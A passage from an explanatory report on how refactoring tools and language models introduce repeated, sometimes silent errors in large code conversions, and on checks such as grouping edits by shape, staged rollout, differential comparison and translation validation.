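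About half of the bugs were in the transformation, the part of the tool that writes the new code. For example, Eclipse's Inline Method copied the contents of a `synchronized` method into its caller but dropped the word `synchronized`, which makes threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) take turns. The researchers' example includes a call that Java forbids without that protection, so the program would normally stop with an error when it ran. Without that call, the mistake might not show until two threads interfered with each other.

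For each of the first three causes, between 12% and 15% of the errors are silent. For type errors the figure is 20%, but that is only seven bugs. Knowing which part of the tool was at fault therefore does little to predict whether anyone would notice the error.

The line between a wrong transformation and a missing precondition is also less clear than it appears in the table. Soares and colleagues describe an edit that Eclipse could have refused, but that JRRT's second version made correctly by writing the replacement differently. The bug would have counted as a missing precondition if Eclipse's developers had added a check, but as a wrong transformation if they had copied JRRT's solution. Part of the difference between 165 and 62 may therefore reflect which kind of repair developers preferred.

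### Which edits fail, and on what code

Extracting code into a new method, variable or class accounted for 149 of the 518 bugs. Inlining, the reverse operation, accounted for 88 and moving code for 80. The individual refactorings with the most bugs were Inline Method (46), Move Method (42) and Extract Method (40).

Wang and colleagues point out that these are also among the most popular refactorings, so more people have a chance to find their bugs. For *One Thousand and One Stories*, Golubev, Kurbatova and colleagues (2021) received complete survey answers from 1,183 users of IntelliJ IDEA and related programs. Renaming was the most popular refactoring, and Pull Up and Push Down were the least popular. Yet Wang and colleagues counted 43 bugs in pulling up and pushing down, almost as many as the 49 in all kinds of renaming. This suggests that moving code between parent and child classes is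 much riskier per use than renaming. The comparison is rough, because only about a quarter of the people surveyed regularly used Java and one bug may affect many edits or very few.

Nearly all the bugs (97%) occurred with the tool's default settings. In 270 reports, the researchers found features of the code that might have triggered the bug. The most frequent were lambda expressions (short functions without a name), with 39 bugs, and generics (which let one piece of code work with several types), with 38. Both often require the tool to work out a type that the programmer has not written down. The researchers do not compare these counts with how often the features occur in ordinary Java code, so we can't tell from them how much riskier a lambda expression makes an edit, but they are still a useful guide to what a tool's tests should include.

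IntelliJ IDEA introduced one silent error when it replaced several identical expressions with a single variable. The original program called `foo("hello")` four times, and each call moved on to the next number in a list, so it printed `hello:1`, `hello:2`, `hello:3` and `hello:4`. The refactored program called `foo` once, stored the result in a variable and used the variable in all four places, so it printed `hello:1` four times.

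Eclipse once had the same bug, and its developers added a check for expressions that change something when they run. IntelliJ IDEA's developers declined to add one, replying that users who choose to replace all occurrences must decide whether that is safe. That would be a poor policy for a tool that edits thousands of files, because nobody will look at each occurrence, though it may be reasonable for four lines on one screen.

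The researchers found this error by trying old bug reports from each tool on the latest versions of the other two. They tested only ten error-prone refactorings that all three tools offer, and found 130 bugs that nobody had reported: 83 in NetBeans, 34 in IntelliJ IDEA and 13 in Eclipse. At the time of writing, they had submitted 21 of these, and developers had confirmed ten and fixed seven of those ten. Only the researchers themselves had judged the other 109 to be bugs. In a later project, Wang, Xu and Tan used a language model to write new test programs from old bug reports (*Testing Refactoring Engine via Historical Bug Report driven LLM*, 2025).

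### From bugs to an error rate

To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many edits programmers made with refactoring tools and how many changed the program's behaviour. Bug reports leave out the successful edits, and although experiments with generated programs include them, those programs are deliberately unusual.

These studies can't be combined into a reliable estimate of the silent error rate. Wang and colleagues' Eclipse reports include 23 silent errors and 170 compilation errors and crashes, while Soares and colleagues' tests of Eclipse found 18 silent errors and 16 compilation errors. In Gligoric and colleagues' study, 1.4% of Java refactorings failed visibly. Multiplying that figure by each study's ratio of silent to visible errors gives a silent error rate of either 0.2% or 1.6%. Even this wide range assumes that every bug spoils about the same number of edits,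 which is unsafe because just two bugs caused the 1,267 failures.

The tests of Rope do not provide a rate either. Oliveira and colleagues reused 1,152 attempted refactorings from an earlier study, *Bugs in the Shadows*, and examined 217 of the resulting edits for changes in behaviour. They found 13 separate bugs, 12 of which Rope's developers accepted. But all the edits were to one library of just over 3,000 lines, and the researchers say their sample is too small for broad claims about how common such errors are.

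### Bugs that follow refactoring in general

Some studies report how often bugs follow refactoring, but they are not about tools, so their figures are not error rates for refactoring tools. For example, *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues, 2025) cites one result that 38% of refactorings led to later bug fixes.

The figure comes from *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, in which Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti (2020) examined the history of 103 Java projects. They used one program to recognise refactorings by comparing successive versions of the code, and another to trace each bug fix back to the commits (saved sets of changes) that had last altered the repaired lines. If such a commit included a refactoring, they treated the refactoring as a possible cause of the bug.

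A refactoring commit can be the last to change a faulty line without having caused the fault. Di Penta and colleagues read a sample of 384 such commits and found that in many of them the bug existed before the refactoring. Programmers also often refactor as part of a large set of changes, which is more likely to contain bugs whatever its purpose.

The larger study repeated a 2012 study of three projects, *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, and confirmed most of its findings. The 2012 study had found that changes to parent and child classes, such as pulling up a method, were especially likely to precede bug fixes, which fits the Pull Up Method example and the many bugs reported in that refactoring. But comparing two versions of the code can't show whether a tool or a person made the edit, and developers often refactor by hand. Golubev and colleagues found that many developers rename things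 with search and replace and move code by copying and pasting.

Ferreira and colleagues followed 12 Java projects for an average of almost seven years, covering 27,450 refactorings. They found that, among pieces of code with signs of poor design, the refactored ones were less prone to bugs than the others. But single refactorings were often followed by bugs.

One example comes from Spring Boot, a framework for building Java applications. In October 2015 a developer moved nine lines into a new method but did not pass it the user's command-line arguments. Four months later a user reported that the program had stopped loading its configuration file after an upgrade. A refactoring tool normally passes the new method any variables the moved code uses, so the developer probably moved the code by hand.

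## Which checks are suited to an error repeated in every file?

Nobody knows how often code-rewriting tools silently change a program's behavior, so a project that runs one on thousands of files has to check its own results. Most projects begin with their existing tests. Other checks use the similarity between the edits or limit the damage from a shared mistake.

### Reading one edit of each shape

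Random sampling works poorly when a fault affects only a rare kind of call site. If 0.1% of files contain the fault, a reviewer who reads 100 random files will miss it about 90% of the time. If 10 files out of 10,000 are faulty, the reviewer would have to read about 2,600 files for a 95% chance of finding one.

It is more efficient to group the edits by shape, meaning the form of an edit when names and layout are ignored:

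1. For each edit, take the code that the tool removed and the code that it added.
2. Replace each name with a placeholder, using the same placeholder wherever that name recurs, and discard spacing and comments.
3. Put edits that now look the same into one group.
4. Read at least one edit from each group, starting with the smallest groups, which contain the unusual cases.

Suppose the toy rule that replaces `len(x) == 0` with `not x` never adds brackets. Its 10,000 edits might form these groups:

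| Old code | New code | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| `len(A) == 0` | `not A` | 9,200 |
| `len(A.B) == 0` | `not A.B` | 750 |
| `len(A(B)) == 0` | `not A(B)` | 40 |
| `len(A or B) == 0` | `not A or B` | 10 |

The edits in the last group are wrong, because Python reads `not A or B` as `(not A) or B`. If `A` is an empty list and `B` is not, the old test is false and the new one is true. A reviewer who reads one edit from each group will see this fault after only four edits.

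The grouping depends on how much detail the shapes keep. If step 2 also replaced numbers, `len(x) == 0` and `len(x) == 1` would fall into the same group, and a reviewer might never see the second. If step 2 kept every name, there would be almost as many groups as edits.

Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes a related method used at Google. A single expert, called a global approver, uses pattern-based tools to approve all the edits in a large-scale change that look as expected, and reads only the anomalies. These usually come from a malfunctioning tool or a conflict with someone else's work. Google used to send more of the edits in such changes to the teams that owned the files, but the teams trusted the senders too much and often gave the edits only a cursory review. The new method assumes that the expected pattern is correct, so a reviewer should read an edit from the largest group with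 particular care.

Shapes don't show what values a program will handle. `not readings` has the same shape whether `readings` is a list or a NumPy array, so grouping would not expose the toy rule's original fault. In C, a reviewer could add each variable's declared type to the shape, but Python code often doesn't declare types. Grouping also can't reveal a mistake inside a function that the new code calls, such as `kmalloc_flex()`. Even with grouping, someone still has to recognise the fault. Trellix's patches were nearly all alike, but reviewers could read one without noticing that it used the wrong library function.

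### Running the tool a second time

The double run takes the least effort of these checks. A programmer runs the tool, saves the result, runs the tool again and looks at what changed. The second run should normally change nothing, because the first has already replaced everything the rules look for. A double run would have exposed the extra brackets that 2to3 added to `print` calls.

Some tools have a good reason to make changes on the second run. One is the Go programming language's `go fix` command, which its developers rewrote for Go 1.26 in February 2026. *Using go fix to modernize Go code* (Donovan, 2026) gives the example of code that uses two `if` statements to keep a number between 0 and 100. The first run replaces one of them with a call to `max`, which lets the next run replace the other with `min`. Donovan advises repeating the command until nothing changes, and says two runs are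 usually enough.

`go fix` may also leave work for a second run when its edits overlap. It combines them one at a time, discards any that conflict with those it has already accepted, and warns the user to run it again. It can't detect every conflict this way. For example, two edits may each remove one of the last two uses of a variable. Either edit is harmless alone, but together they leave the variable unused, which Go treats as a compilation error.

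The programmer should run a tool like this repeatedly until it stops making changes, and read the edits from later runs as a separate group. If it never stops, two of its rules may be undoing each other's changes.

If running the tool a second time changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the edits are right. The toy rule passes this check because `not x` no longer contains the pattern it matches. A second run reveals rules that wrongly match their own output, but not wrong edits that the tool leaves unchanged.

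### Trying awkward cases

A developer can also write a small program of cases that might confuse the tool, run it before and after the edit, and compare the results. For the toy rule, the program should include `None`, an empty list, expressions that need brackets, and a list and an array that each contain a single zero. Each case takes only a few lines, and the developer can rerun them all whenever the rule changes.

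Go's developers learned the value of testing empty inputs from a rule that replaced `append([]string{}, s...)` with `slices.Clone(s)`. Both make a copy of `s`, a Go list known as a slice. But when `s` was empty, the old code returned an empty slice, while the new code could return `nil`, Go's value for a missing slice. The two often behave alike, but Go's standard library writes an empty slice to a JSON file as `[]` and a missing one as `null`. Donovan reports that the developers had to leave this rule out of `go fix`.

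A tiny program can reveal an error in a rewriting rule, as a test by Ruff's developers (2025) shows. Ruff has a rule that replaces Python's `exit()` with `sys.exit()`. The developers applied it to the program `exit((2,))`, which passes a tuple containing the number 2. The original program's exit code, the number it returns when it ends, was 1, and the edited program's was 2. With an empty tuple, the code changed from 1 to 0, which means success, so a script that relied on the exit code would continue despite the failure.

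This method depends on someone thinking of the right cases, but developers can borrow cases from other projects. When developers of the Ladybird web browser rewrote the part that searches text for patterns, they imported the pattern-search tests from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and WebKit, Safari's browser engine (Ladybird, 2026). Generated programs, such as those Soares and colleagues used to test refactoring tools, can also include combinations that nobody would think to write. Donovan wants better checklists of surprising cases for Go, and a test system that would check whether edits preserve a program's behaviour.

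### Changing a few files first

A project can also apply the edits in stages. If the first stage goes badly, the mistake has reached 50 files instead of 8,000.

Google splits a large change into parts, called shards, that it can test and submit separately. Wright says the cause of a test failure is fairly easy to find among 25 files but very hard among 10,000. But testing shards separately may run the same tests many times. For shards that affect many tests, Google therefore runs all the affected tests once for the whole group, then tests each shard separately using only the tests that failed.

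Google also ignores tests that have recently failed at random. Wright admits that a shard could in theory introduce a fault that only one of these tests would detect, but says this is very rare. Ignoring them is reasonable for edits that Google already trusts, but riskier for a new rule, whose mistakes might show up only in those tests.

Tests are over quickly, whereas some faults appear only after the program has been in use for a while. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* describes a system that waits for such faults. Uber's software consists of thousands of separate services that share code. In an analysis of 500,000 commits to its Go code, 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. Uber releases large changes as follows:

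1. It ranks the services in six tiers, from the most critical (tier 0) to the least critical (tier 5).
2. It releases the change to tier 5 and monitors for alerts, crashes and other failures.
3. When enough of those services have updated successfully, it allows the release to tier 4, and so on.
4. If too many fail, it notifies the author and stops services from installing the change without a fix.

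Waiting can make a release too slow. With Uber's first settings, tier 1 services would have waited 40 hours for even a well-timed release, and many releases would not have finished within the week. Uber used a simulation to find settings that would let a release reach every tier within 24 hours if it began between Monday and Wednesday.

Staging works very well against a fault that affects every file, because the first few services will fail. It is much less effective against a rare one. If 0.1% of services are affected and the first stage contains 100 typical services, the chance of missing the fault is again about 90%. A project can improve its chances of catching the fault by choosing files with many different edit shapes for the first stage. Waiting a day is enough to reveal a crash at startup, but a mistake in code that runs at the end of each month could go unnoticed. If a service returns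 wrong answers without setting off an alert, Uber's system counts the release as a success.

### Comparing the old program with the new one

Differential comparison, which Soares and colleagues used to test refactoring tools, also suits a mass edit, because the old program's output serves as the right answer for each test and nobody has to work it out.

If an edit should not change the compiled program, a project can check this without running it. The project compiles the code before and after the edit with the same compiler and settings, removes details such as dates and line numbers, and checks that the rest is identical. Torvalds's removal of `GFP_KERNEL` should pass this check because the argument he deleted had become the default. An exact match is very strong evidence that the edit made no difference, since the processor would receive the same instructions. But it covers only the code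 included in that build, so a project may need to repeat the comparison for other types of computer.

This method would not have helped with the earlier conversion to `kmalloc_obj()` and `kmalloc_flex()`. The new functions were supposed to produce different instructions, so a difference would not have indicated a mistake.

In 2026, Ladybird's developers translated part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust and compared the two versions unusually thoroughly. This was one large translation, not a small edit repeated in many files, but the problem was similar because a single error could affect every website that used the same feature. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes directing two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which wrote about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The code converts JavaScript into a syntax tree and then into bytecode,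 a list of simple instructions that the engine carries out. Kling required the Rust version to produce exactly the same output as the C++ version.

The C++ version's own output could vary between runs, because its numbering of variables depended on the order in which a data structure happened to list their names. Kling sorted the names and made other choices predictable before adding the Rust code (Kling and InvalidUsernameException, 2026). Developers could then run both versions side by side, and Ladybird's comparison code printed both results if they differed.

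Kling reported no new failures in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running and found their output identical. The announcement doesn't include the number of differences this comparison exposed during the translation, so it is hard to judge how many errors it prevented.

Over the next few weeks, developers found several problems that the comparison had missed:

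- The engine could crash if it cleared unused memory while the Rust code was compiling a program. Five of the places where compilation could start had protection against this, but two did not. The comparison looked only at the output, which could be correct even when the memory handling was not. Kling (2026) fixed this on 25 February, a day after adding the Rust code.
- On 1 March, Kling extended the comparison to code inside functions. Ladybird compiles a function only when a program first needs it, and the comparison had covered only the code outside functions. Most JavaScript is inside functions, so the earlier claim that all the bytecode was identical went further than the comparison had.
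- The Rust version had faithfully reproduced a bug in the C++ version that made Volkswagen's German website go blank. The developer InvalidUsernameException fixed it on 8 March.

The Volkswagen bug concerned the order in which JavaScript evaluates an expression. The same developer then asked a language model for related test cases, which led to three more bugs, as InvalidUsernameException and Kling (2026) record. One involved expressions like this:

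```js
function f(a) { return a + (a = 5); }
```

`f(1)` should return 6, because JavaScript reads the first `a` before changing it to 5. A compiler that does not save the first value may add 5 and 5 and return 10. If both versions make this mistake, their output matches and the comparison does not detect it. The comparison still serves its purpose, which was to show that the translation had introduced no differences.

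Exact comparison also restricted how the developers could write the new code. Kling deliberately copied how the C++ version assigned storage to variables, even though the result was not natural Rust, and left the tidying for later. The developers removed the comparison on 19 March and deleted about 20,000 lines of the old C++ code the same month. In April another developer fixed a crash that occurred when the Rust code tried to convert certain non-English text to a number, according to Kling's log (2026). The log does not record whether the translation introduced this fault, and by then the developers could no longer simply switch on the old version to check.

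### Proving each result or approving the tool

Even a good comparison tries only some of the possible inputs. Translation validation is a way to cover them all. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation*, proposed it in 1998 for compilers and other programs that translate code. Their aim was to prove that each translation was correct, without having to prove that the translator would always be correct. The process has three steps:

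1. The translator produces its output as usual.
2. A second program, the analyser, examines the original and the translation. It either writes a proof that they agree or gives a counterexample, which is a case where they behave differently.
3. A third program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof.

An error in the analyser could cause it to approve many bad translations, so Pnueli and colleagues made the proof checker simple enough for a person to verify almost just by reading it.

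The researchers first had to define what it means for a translation to agree with the original program. Their example is a program that reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads another. The C translation takes several small steps for each step of the original, so the two cannot match at every moment. The researchers therefore compare them at one point in each cycle of the C program, after it has finished its calculations. The translation is correct if the original program could also have produced every sequence of values seen at that point.

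For the toy rule, the analyser would have to prove that `len(x) == 0` and `not x` give the same result for every value `x` might hold at a particular call site. This is easy if `x` is always an ordinary list. If `x` might be an array, the analyser could produce `numpy.array([0])` as a counterexample. Because it examines each call site separately, it could approve the 9,990 safe edits and reject the ten unsafe ones, even if nobody had guessed that arrays would cause trouble.

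The method is difficult to apply because the analyser needs an exact description of what both pieces of code do, including any functions they call. An analyser that read the definition of `kmalloc_flex()` could have found the inverted test, but one that assumed the function worked as documented would have missed it. An analyser may also fail to find a proof for a correct edit, and someone then has to investigate. In a later *Translation Validation* paper, Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel note that the task becomes harder as translators make more elaborate improvements to the code. In 2000, Necula applied the method to the GNU C compiler by comparing the program before and after each stage of compilation. *VOC* (Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues, 2003) presents a general method for compilers that rearrange code to make it faster.

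In aviation, a company can instead qualify the software tool by gathering evidence that it is reliable enough for a particular use. DO-330, a standard published in 2011 by the industry body RTCA, sets out how to do this. If a code generator has the right qualification, the company can omit some of the checks it would otherwise have to make on the generated code. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to tools that could introduce errors into the most critical aircraft software, and it requires detailed evidence about how the developers specified, built and tested the tool.

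Qualification makes sense for a generator that a company will use for years with few changes, especially if checking each output is expensive. It also encourages the developers to find faults in the generator itself. But testing and documentation don't prove that a tool is free of errors. If an error remains, the tool will repeat it in every program that needs the affected feature, and the company may have dropped the check that would have caught it.

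Translation validation is better suited to tools that change often. Pnueli and colleagues argued that proving a compiler correct tends to "freeze" its design, because even a small revision means redoing the proof. Qualification has a similar drawback, since the company must assess each change to the tool and may have to repeat some of the work. There is little reason to qualify a rule that will be used for one conversion and then discarded, so it makes more sense to check the edits. A full proof is often impractical, but the other checks also examine what the tool produced.

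### Labelling risky rules

Toolmakers can't check the edits that other people will make with their tools, so many tell users which rules are risky. Ruff's manual explains that Python's flexibility makes it hard to be certain about even simple edits, so the tool divides them into safe and unsafe ones. Ruff applies safe edits whenever a user asks it to fix code, but applies unsafe edits only if the user adds the option `--unsafe-fixes`.

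Ruff's developers had labelled each edit as one to apply always, sometimes or never, but the labels did not at first control which edits Ruff made. Blue's *Update CLI to respect fix applicability* describes the change that put the labels into effect. After it, Ruff made the "sometimes" edits only on request and stopped making the "never" edits.

Ruff's documentation explains some of its safety labels. For example, one rule replaces code that pairs each item in a list with the next, such as `zip(letters, letters[1:])`, with `pairwise(letters)`. Ruff always labels this edit unsafe because a programmer can define a class for which `letters[1:]` does not behave like the rest of `letters`. The edit may also delete comments.

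Go's developers set themselves a stricter standard. Go (2024) says that users should be able to apply all the suggested edits at once without changing how a program behaves, and that a rule which breaks this promise has a serious bug. There is no "unsafe" category for users to switch on. The developers instead disabled several rules by default, two of them because they could change a program's results:

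| Rule | Old code | New code | Why it is off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `appendclipped` | `append([]T(nil), s...)` | `slices.Clone(s)` | may confuse an empty slice with a missing one |
| `slicesdelete` | `append(s[:i], s[j:]...)` | `slices.Delete(s, i, j)` | also clears leftover items in memory |
| `bloop` | `for range b.N` | `for b.Loop()` | can alter the timing of very short speed tests |
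| `fmtappendf` | `[]byte(fmt.Sprintf(...))` | `fmt.Appendf(nil, ...)` | not better in every respect |

The problem with `slicesdelete` is easy to overlook because the original and rewritten code shorten the slice in the same way. But `slices.Delete` also sets the unused items at the end to zero, so any other part of the program that still refers to that memory will now read zeros there.

Where possible, the developers kept a rule and added preconditions that limit when it applies. The rule that introduces `min` and `max` skips floating-point values, because these can include NaN ("not a number"), which the new functions may handle differently from the code they replace. Another rule skips any package that contains instructions for Kubebuilder, a tool that may interpret the same code differently.

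The developers have not applied their standard consistently. One rule replaces a loop that searches a slice with a single call to `slices.Contains`. The documentation warns that any side effects of the expression for the wanted item will now happen once instead of once for every item. This closely resembles IntelliJ IDEA's mistake of calling `foo("hello")` once instead of four times. Yet the documentation does not say that this rule is off by default.

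A label can record only the risks that developers already know about. It also covers every edit of a given kind, although the danger depends on the code being edited. A sensible way to use the labels is to apply the safe edits first and save them separately, then apply the unsafe rules one at a time and read at least one example of each form of edit. Go's developers also recommend running one of their rules by itself, but for a different reason. The rule only replaces `interface{}` with the shorter `any`, and it makes so many edits that reviewers can find the others more easily when it runs separately.

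### Repairing the files

When a mistake gets through, the best repair depends on where the mistake is. If it is in a function that the edited code calls, correcting that function may be enough, as it was in the Linux kernel. If another program generated the files, someone should correct the generator, or its next run will bring the mistake back. `go fix` discards its edits to generated files for this reason. Otherwise, the project has to choose between reverting the edits and running a corrected rule.

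Reverting is the better choice when the program is doing harm and nobody yet knows how many edits are wrong. It restores the old code everywhere, including the places where the new code was right, and gives the developers time to investigate. It works only if the old code can still run. If the project has since deleted a function that the old code used, it must restore that too. Reverting is simplest when the tool's edits are in their own commit, so Donovan advises users to save any other work before running `go fix`.

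A corrected rule makes more sense when most of the edits are right and the developers understand the fault. The corrected rule often won't match the files as they now stand, so the developers can work from the old version:

1. Retrieve the files as they were just before the faulty run.
2. Apply the faulty rule to one copy and the corrected rule to another.
3. Compare the two copies, which will differ only where the correction matters.
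4. Apply those differences to the current files.

Step 4 is easy if nobody has touched the affected lines. Suppose the faulty rule changed `if len(readings) == 0:` to `if not readings:`, and a programmer later extended the line to `if not readings or paused:`. The correction no longer matches the line, so somebody must write `if len(readings) == 0 or paused:` by hand. Reverting the original edit would cause the same conflict. If programmers change 2% of the edited lines each month, about 11% will have changed after six months, which is more than 1,100 lines in a conversion with 10,000 edits.

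Programmers may also have copied the faulty code into new files. Wright notes that engineers tend to use existing code as a model, which is one reason old functions are hard to remove. Google's code-review system warns anyone who adds a new use of a function that the company is trying to remove. A similar warning would work for a distinctive mistake such as Trellix's use of `commonprefix()`, but not for `not x`, which is usually correct.

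Later edits that compensate for the mistake are the hardest to deal with. A programmer might notice that the program ignores a single measurement of zero and, without knowing why, add a line elsewhere that counts it. If the project then restores `len(readings) == 0`, the program will count that measurement twice. The two edits are in different places, so they merge without a conflict, and the program still compiles.

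## Does a language model repeat the same mistake across its edits?

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model generates each edit separately, so it can convert one file correctly and make a mistake in the next, even if the two are almost identical. Its mistakes are still not independent, because every file goes through the same model with mostly the same instructions. Experiments show that a model often repeats a mistake, and engineers at Google, Airbnb and Bloomberg all ran into recurring errors in large conversions. None of them measured how strongly the errors in one bulk run are correlated.

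### One prompt and thousands of answers

In a typical bulk edit, a program sends the model a prompt made up of standard instructions and the contents of one file. The model returns the new code or a list of changed lids. The program compiles the result and runs the tests. If something fails, it prompts the model again, often with the error message added. It then moves on to the next file.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) includes several such prompts. One is for replacing Joda-Time, an older Java library for dates and times, with Java's own. It lists hints an engineer might give a colleague, such as which new function corresponds to which old one. The model has no memory of the files it has already edited, so it can't tell whether a function in another file still takes the old kind of date. Google's engineers therefore tried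 to put files that depended on each other into the same prompt.

The same prompt can also produce different edits. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose each word. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word. In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) used one version of a model at temperature zero and still got varying results. They had the model edit each file three times and picked at random from the successful attempts.

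Engineers at Bloomberg asked a model to sort Python packages into types before converting them. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could give the same package different types on different runs. The engineers replaced this step with a lookup table.

### Where shared errors come from

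One source of shared error is the instructions. Google's advertising business stored many ID numbers as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and needed to change them to 64-bit integers before the numbers ran out. Ziftci and colleagues illustrate the work with an imaginary toy shop, whose code includes this test of the first bit of an ID:

```java
firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31)
```

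In a 64-bit number the first bit is at position 63, so the 31 must change too. If it doesn't, the program still compiles but silently tests the wrong bit. The prompt included instructions to use the new type, make "proper" updates to the code that used it, and put large ID numbers in the tests. It did not mention bit positions, so the result depended on whether the model detected the problem in each file.

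A wrong instruction could do more damage than a missing one. Google's engineers warned in their Joda-Time prompt that an `Interval` includes its starting moment but not its end, and that an exact replacement must do the same. If they had written that both ends were included, the model would probably have followed them in most files. The code would still have compiled, but an event at midnight could have counted towards two days.

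A model can also repeat a mistake because of a gap in what it has learned. Google's model had seen too little code in the programming language Dart, and Ziftci and colleagues found that it did a smaller share of the work on IDs that appeared in a lot of Dart code. A narrower problem can occur in Python, where the name that a program imports can differ from the name of the package to install. For example, a program that imports `PIL` needs the package `pillow`. A model that has learned the wrong package for a module is likely to choose it in many of the projects that use that module.

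At Bloomberg, a wrong choice of package could pass every automatic check and fail only when the application ran. Corchero and colleagues built one company-wide table listing which package supplied each module that programs used, so that the choice was not left to the model. This makes the choices consistent, but a wrong entry would affect every project that used the module, just as a wrong rule would.

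The model can also copy a fault from code in the prompt. Airbnb's engineers used a model to convert tests from Enzyme, an old testing library, to React Testing Library. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, Covey-Brandt writes that a prompt could include up to 50 related files, including tests from the same directory, so that the new tests would follow each team's habits. If one of those files contained a test that could never fail, the model might write more like it, and the copies would cluster in that team's directory. Covey-Brandt does not describe this happening, and no one has measured how often models copy faults from the prompt during a bulk edit.

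A developer who finds a recurring error can try to trace its source by correcting the instruction, removing the examples or changing the model, one at a time. Each version needs several runs, because an improvement in a single run may be due to chance.

### Invented packages

The clearest measurements of repetition concern made-up packages. Python and JavaScript programmers download packages from public registries, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) used 16 models to generate 576,000 pieces of code. The models made 2.23 million package recommendations, of which 19.7% were for packages that did not exist.

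To find out whether these were random errors, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. They did this for Python with four models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and counted how often the original invented name came back:

| Times the same name returned in ten repeats | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| none | 39% |
| one to nine | 18% |
| all ten | 43% |

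If each name had an independent 50% chance of returning each time, only about one in a thousand would have returned all ten times. Applying the variance formula from the first section to the figures in the table gives a correlation of at least 0.8 between repeats of the same prompt. The model therefore makes some mistakes almost every time it answers a particular question, and others only occasionally.

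This correlation doesn't apply directly to a bulk edit, because the researchers repeated the same question, whereas a bulk edit puts a different file in each prompt. They also chose questions that had already produced wrong answers. The correlation between edits to different files is probably much lower than 0.8, but even a correlation of 0.01 matters across 10,000 edits, as the first section's table showed.

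*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) provides some evidence about repetition across different questions. In April 2026, Churilov asked each of five newer models nearly 40,000 of the earlier study's programming questions, once each. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate, mentioned invented packages 1,098 times but used only 605 different names.

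The other 493 mentions repeated a name. Churilov's figures imply that about 935 answers contained an invented package, so at most about 163 of the repeats could have occurred within a single answer. The rest, at least about 330, came from answers to different questions. Models therefore do repeat a mistake when the task changes, though less regularly than when the prompt stays the same. Stronger models have appeared since Churilov's test, and a coding agent that can look up packages in a registry could avoid many of these mistakes.

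In a bulk edit, an invented package name normally causes a visible error, because the installation fails. If somebody has since registered the name, the package installs without an error. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names invented by the five models he tested had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malicious software. If a model repeated such a name across a company's projects, each project would install the same package.

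### Old bugs that return

Models learn from public code, which includes many bugs that programmers later fixed. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce those bugs. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects, and gave seven models the code before each faulty line. They then compared the first line each model wrote with both the faulty original and the later correction. They repeated the experiment five times for each model.

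One of the bugs was in code that compared two shapes, `p1` and `p2`. The original programmer had set up both halves of the comparison from `p1`:

```java
iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null)   // faulty
iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null)   // corrected
```

GPT-3.5 wrote the faulty version. On average, each model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the correction, 149 that matched or resembled the bug, and others that resembled neither. GPT-4o reproduced the bug exactly in 152 cases and the correction exactly in 151.

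The exact matches are the strongest evidence, since a line that only resembles a bug may be correct. Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the faulty lines were identical to the old bug, although their counts for the seven models total 415 out of 1,043, or 40%. The proportion ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

The researchers attribute these matches to memory, and the high figure for GPT-4o supports that explanation. But a model could also arrive at the same bug independently. Anyone who has just written a similar line can easily write `p1` twice by mistake, and the code before a bug may lead a person and a model to make the same error. The distinction matters little to someone checking a bulk edit, because either cause could produce the mistake again wherever similar code occurs.

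Guo and colleagues generated several answers at different temperatures and chose the one most similar to the rest, but this did not remove the problem. Among the chosen lines that resembled either the buggy or the corrected version, only about half were closer to the corrected one. Voting helps when errors are scattered, because the correct answer then tends to be the most common, but it selects the mistake if the model makes the same one most of the time.

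These were all older models, and each bug appeared only once in the experiment. The study therefore shows that models can reproduce known bugs, but not how often one model would spread the same bug through thousands of files.

### Errors in large conversions

Companies have now used models for conversions as large as those that once needed fixed rules. One of the largest was the rewriting of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. The engineers' reports describe the errors less thoroughly than the amount of work:

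| Conversion | Size | Model's contribution | Errors or corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ID numbers | 595 sets of changes | 69% of edited characters | needless layout changes, added comments, irrelevant edits |
| Google, JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 | 5,359 files | about 87% of its code kept unchanged | 13% changed or dropped |
| Airbnb, Enzyme tests | about 3,500 files | 97% of files completed | common problems, fixed in groups |
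| Bloomberg, packaging and build files | 2,333 pull requests, 729 merged | wrote the Python changes; extracted data for the C++ ones | repeated oversights, wrong packages |
| Bun, Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig | about a million lines of code | 19 faults found after merging |

The percentages are not success rates. Ziftci and colleagues counted each insertion, deletion or replacement of one character as an edit, for a total of 93,574. People had to finish some files because the model made mistakes, and others because the file was too long for the model or the tests were already failing. People further edited 229 of the 443 sets of changes that the model started. Nikolov and colleagues, who describe the same kind of conversion, found that people usually had to undo at least some of the model's changes because they were wrong or unnecessary.

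Some of those errors followed a pattern. Google's model sometimes spread one line of code over several without changing what the code did, or added a comment that repeated the name of a value. These errors are harmless and easy to detect automatically. Google's program discarded any edit that left the syntax tree unchanged.

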